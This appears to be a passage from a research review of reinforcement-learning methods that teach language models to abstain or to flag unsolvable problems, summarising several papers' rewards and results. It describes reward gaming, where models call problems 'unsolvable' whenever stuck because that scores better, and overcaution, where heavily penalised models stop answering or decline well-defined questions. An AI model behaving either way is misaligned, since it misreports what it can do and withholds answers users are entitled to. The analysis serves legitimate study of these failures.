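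Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too often if the penalty for wrong answers is too high. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen2.5 model that solved about 70% of grade-school maths problems, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but ended up answering at most 3% of the problems when it was about 9. A penalty of 9 makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, so a calibrated model would still have answered the problems it nearly always solved.

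### Separate rewards for "unsolvable" and "beyond my capabilities"

A model needs separate phrases for "cannot be determined" and "I cannot decide" to learn when to use each. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides two. Its method, UnsolvableRL, uses solvable and unsolvable versions of number puzzles, routes through networks, grid puzzles called Hitori, mazes and competition maths problems. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should write "unsolvable" if it believes that the problem is unsolvable, and "Beyond my capabilities" if its reasoning is still confused after a long attempt and it is likely to be wrong.

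| Response | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

In the last row, β is the share of correct responses in the group, τ is a target for that share, and λ sets the size of the reward. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.4, the reward for an abstention is about 0.32 if 1 of 12 responses is correct and −0.35 if 9 are. The abstention reward therefore depends on how well the model does on that problem, while the reward for "unsolvable" depends only on the problem.

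Peng and colleagues raise the target τ from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 training steps. An improving model would soon exceed a fixed target, and it would then lose points for abstaining even on problems it still often got wrong.

After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of solvable ones, up from 43.4%. To find out what caused the gains, the researchers also trained versions without the unsolvable problems, without the penalty of 0.5, and without both. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of solvable problems solved, then the percentage of unsolvable problems recognised.

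| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 | 15.9 / 34.6 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 | 39.6 / 4.1 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 | – |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 | – |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 | 40.1 / 46.3 |
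| Both kinds, with penalty, longer training | 69.4 / 87.5 | 25.5 / 76.4 | 51.3 / 58.9 |

When the Llama model was trained on solvable problems alone, its detection rate fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. "Unsolvable" never earned a reward in that run, so every group with a correct answer made the word less likely. The share of responses in which the model wrote "Beyond my capabilities" also fell, from 34.5% to 3.0%. With the penalty added, the smaller Qwen model's detection rate fell sharply too.

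Peng and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn to detect unsolvable problems without training on some. Their Qwen results without the penalty contradict this, since detection rose by 24 points in the larger model and 27 in the smaller one. The rise was largest on number puzzles, where the model must make 24 from a few numbers. Qwen3-4B went from recognising 17% of the impossible puzzles to 92%, though it saw none in training.

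The effect of the penalty is less certain. When the training set included both kinds of problem, the larger model scored 2 points higher on solvable problems with the penalty than without it, and about 3 points lower on unsolvable ones. The researchers trained each version in the main experiments only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

#### "Unsolvable" is not Unknown

The unsolvable problems either have no solution or contain contradictory conditions. If a search shows that a maze has no route, the statement "This maze has a route" is False. A maths problem with contradictory conditions corresponds to a set of inconsistent premises. The premises of an Unknown item, however, are consistent with more than one answer. A model that can detect a contradiction may still miss that a fact is absent, so these results do not show that the models would identify Unknown items.

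The scheme would also work for logic items, given different data. A correct True, False or Unknown would earn 1 point, an incorrect Unknown would lose half a point, and "I cannot decide" would have its own reward.

A model can also get a high detection rate by answering "unsolvable" whenever it fails to find a solution. Qwen3-1.7B may have done this on the easy mazes. Before training, it solved none of the solvable ones but called 85.6% of the unsolvable ones unsolvable. After training, it still solved none, and its detection rate rose to 95.2%. Separate figures for how often the models called solvable problems unsolvable would show whether this happened.

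The reward can encourage the same habit. In an appendix, Peng and colleagues calculate the expected reward for a model that solves only 10% of solvable problems. With the penalty of 0.5, writing "unsolvable" is better than attempting an answer once the model's estimate that the problem is unsolvable exceeds 37.5%. A stuck model can therefore do better by writing "unsolvable" even when it rates a solution as slightly more likely than not, unless "Beyond my capabilities" has a higher expected reward.

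#### How little the abstention changed

Across all tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote "Beyond my capabilities" 5.9% of the time before training and 6.9% after it. The figures for each task are rounded to whole percentages, and "Correct" is the average of the scores on solvable and unsolvable problems.

| Task | Correct before | Abstained before | Correct after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed routes through networks | 47 | 25 | 68 | 27 |
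| Open routes through networks | 47 | 12 | 76 | 19 |
| Hitori | 21 | 4 | 79 | 2 |
| Number puzzles | 49 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Easy mazes | 44 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Hard mazes | 39 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| Competition maths | 41 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

On competition maths, the trained model was wrong 45% of the time and never abstained. On the network tasks, where it had already abstained before training, it learned to do so more appropriately. Before training, 23% of its responses on open routes that weren't correct were abstentions, compared with 79% afterwards. Training thus had a large effect on the model's use of "cannot be determined" in all tasks, but on its use of "I cannot decide" only in tasks where it already abstained.

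#### The comparison with TruthRL

Peng and colleagues also trained the Qwen models with TruthRL's reward and found that it made them too cautious. For Qwen3-1.7B, they report an accuracy of 39.0% and an abstention rate of 18.6% under TruthRL, compared with 45.5% and 10.6% for "our method". But the second pair of figures comes from the version without unsolvable problems or the penalty, so the comparison tests only their abstention reward. With the full method, the figures were 50.9% and 9.5%. They also write that TruthRL's accuracy was below "even the baseline", although the untrained model's accuracy was 32.4%.

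With TruthRL, 42.4% of responses were wrong, compared with 43.9% for the version in the comparison. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 28.6% and 31.9%. TruthRL also abstained more, so which version is better depends on how harmful an error is. The full method did better than both with Qwen3-4B, with about 15% of responses wrong, but it also had training problems of the second kind.

### Acting on a verdict

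A model may correctly reach the verdict "cannot be determined" and still give an answer, as s1.1 did when it identified that the ladder's length was missing but gave a speed anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. For each response to a question with missing information, a language model judged whether the reasoning identified that information was missing, and a second judgement recorded whether the final answer abstained.

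The researchers first trained two reasoning models with a simple reward, which they call plain RL.

| Final response | Information missing | Question well defined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | +1 | −1 |
| Correct answer | – | +1 |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |

The *Judge-Then-Solve* method makes the model assess whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists what it knows, checks whether anything is missing, and writes ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it writes UNANSWERABLE, it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for the correct format and 1 point if the final response matches the assessment. A length bonus or penalty of at most 0.1 applies only to failures.

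| | Noticed the problem | Abstained | Abstained after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking** | | | |
| Before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to check first, no training | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| Plain RL | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | | | |
| Before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
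| Instruction to check first, no training | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| Plain RL | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the *detection-to-abstention gap*. They report in their discussion that Qwen, after plain RL, detected missing information in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, but their results tables give the detection rate as 69.4%, as above. The gap after training is therefore about 14 or 6 points, depending on which detection rate is correct. Before training it was about 32 points.

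In the paper, abstention means that the model judges the question's conditions insufficient and acts on that verdict. During training, the grader is instructed to count a response as an abstention only if it says that the conditions are insufficient. "I can't work this out" does not qualify, and on a well-defined question it could earn at most 0 points, the first table's reward for a wrong answer.

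The test for abstention on AbstentionBench questions is broader and accepts "I don't know". But five people examined 200 responses that the test had counted as abstentions and found that every one identified the missing condition. The responses described what was wrong with the question, and almost none of this evidence concerns whether a model can recognise its own limits. The gap is therefore between reaching a verdict and acting on it.

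Judge-Then-Solve almost closed the gap in both models, but it also produced false verdicts. Before training, the models answered all the well-defined questions. Afterwards, Qwen declined 5.3% of them and DeepSeek 7.6%. Qwen's accuracy on these questions fell from 97.5% to 93.4%, and DeepSeek's from 91.8% to 86.8%. When Qwen was trained only to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning, it declined 23.2%.

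A stuck model has some incentive to make such mistakes. Let u be the probability it assigns to information being missing, and s its chance of solving the question if nothing is missing. Under the plain reward, the expected reward is 2u − 1 for declining and (1 − u)s for answering. If s is 0.9, declining has the higher expected reward when u is above about 66%. If s is 0.1, the threshold falls to about 52%. A model that is bad at a problem should therefore call it unanswerable on weaker evidence, even though its difficulty with the problem is not evidence about whether information is missing.

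### Does training instil these responses or amplify them?

Training can teach a model a response it never gave before, or make it give more often a response it already gave sometimes. GRPO tends to do the latter because it can only reinforce responses that appear in the group it samples from the model. ANCHOR and the first stage of Judge-Then-Solve supply responses from outside the model, so they are better suited to teaching new ones.

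Much of the evidence on verdicts suggests that training amplifies an ability models already have. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, telling the untrained models to check for missing information produced as many abstentions as plain RL in DeepSeek and slightly more in Qwen, so the models could evidently already do most of what plain RL taught them.

If plain RL had left Qwen detecting missing information only as often as before, but abstaining in 91.7% of those cases, its abstention rate would have risen to about 49%. That accounts for 27 of the 42 points by which the rate actually rose. The same calculation accounts for 18 of DeepSeek's 34 points. By this rough estimate, more than half of each model's gain came from acting on verdicts it was already reaching, and the rest came from detecting missing information more often.

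Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiment shows how much the starting point matters. They changed the reward so that DERIVABLE earned b points even without a proof, and UNDERIVABLE earned r points if the list passed the check. On an underivable goal, the false answer always earned b, while the correct verdict earned pr on average, where p is the share of the model's lists that pass. If pr exceeds b, GRPO should favour the correct verdict. No run that started with pr above b collapsed in any of the seven sets, which also covered judging computer programs and the maths problems with "I don't know".

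With r at 1.39 times b, a model that started with p at 66% recognised between 20% and 47% of underivable goals after training. When the researchers used the reward for valid evidence to raise p to 77% before this training, the model recognised 78% to 82% with the same r and b. The preliminary training also made the model's answers on derivable goals more stable, so the higher p may not explain the whole difference.

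Below the threshold, some runs recovered because the model's lists improved before it stopped writing them. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that awarded points for the correct verdict at random, at the same average rate as at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with real checking kept the correct verdict, two ended in between, and two collapsed. All nine controls collapsed. Checking the evidence therefore improved the skill rather than simply amplifying a fixed one.

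The collapsed models also seem to have kept the distinction between derivable and underivable goals. In ten such models, a probe the researchers had fitted before reinforcement learning still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time. The training had changed the models' answers more than the information in their internal states.

UnsolvableRL gives examples of both effects. Before training, Qwen3-4B already solved 81% of solvable number puzzles, and training on solvable puzzles alone was enough to make it recognise most of the impossible ones. On Hitori, it recognised 6.5% of impossible grids before training, 20% after training on solvable problems only, and 87% when the training also included unsolvable ones. That looks more like a new skill, although the model already recognised a few impossible grids before training.

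Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence of amplification for abstention. They sampled several answers to each question from the untrained Llama model and took a majority vote. With more samples, the model abstained more often and made fewer errors. The model therefore already tended to abstain on the right questions before TruthRL training, but a single answer often didn't show it. The unchanged zeros for Qwen3-4B on mazes and maths also fit this account.

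However, a rate of zero in a test does not prove that a model never gives a response. Qwen3-1.7B never wrote "Beyond my capabilities" on hard mazes before training, but did so 6.8% of the time after UnsolvableRL and 24% after TruthRL. Nobody has shown whether the phrase was initially too rare to appear in the test or the model learned it on the network tasks and carried it over to the mazes.

Abstention is also harder to study than the verdict because the right answer changes during training. An unsettled item keeps the same label, so a researcher can check a model's verdicts against it before and after training. Whether "I cannot decide" is appropriate depends on what the model can currently do, and a problem that is too hard at the first step may be easy by the three hundredth. Wei and colleagues saw a sign of this when they gave a model a full point for abstaining on questions it had failed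 before training. Its truthfulness score (correct answers minus wrong ones) fell from 37.2 to 32.7 on CRAG. They attribute the fall to the fixed list of questions, which did not reflect what the model had since learned.

A comparison with pretrained base models, before any instruction tuning, is missing. In these papers, "base" usually means the model from which reinforcement learning starts, and all of those models had already learned to follow instructions or to imitate another model's reasoning. The comparisons of base and instruction-tuned Gemma models showed that such earlier training can itself change how often a model answers Unknown. Reinforcement learning may therefore amplify a tendency that an earlier stage of training introduced. AbstentionBench does include base models, but it counts "cannot be determined" and "I cannot decide" together.

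A suitable experiment would start with a pretrained model, using a few worked examples to teach it the format. The prompt would offer True, False, Unknown and "I cannot decide", and the researchers would collect several hundred responses to each item before any further training. They could see whether the model ever supports Unknown with two valid situations, and whether it writes "I cannot decide" more often on items it usually gets wrong. Repeating the measurements after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning would show the stage at which each response appears, and whether later stages make it more accurate or only more frequent.
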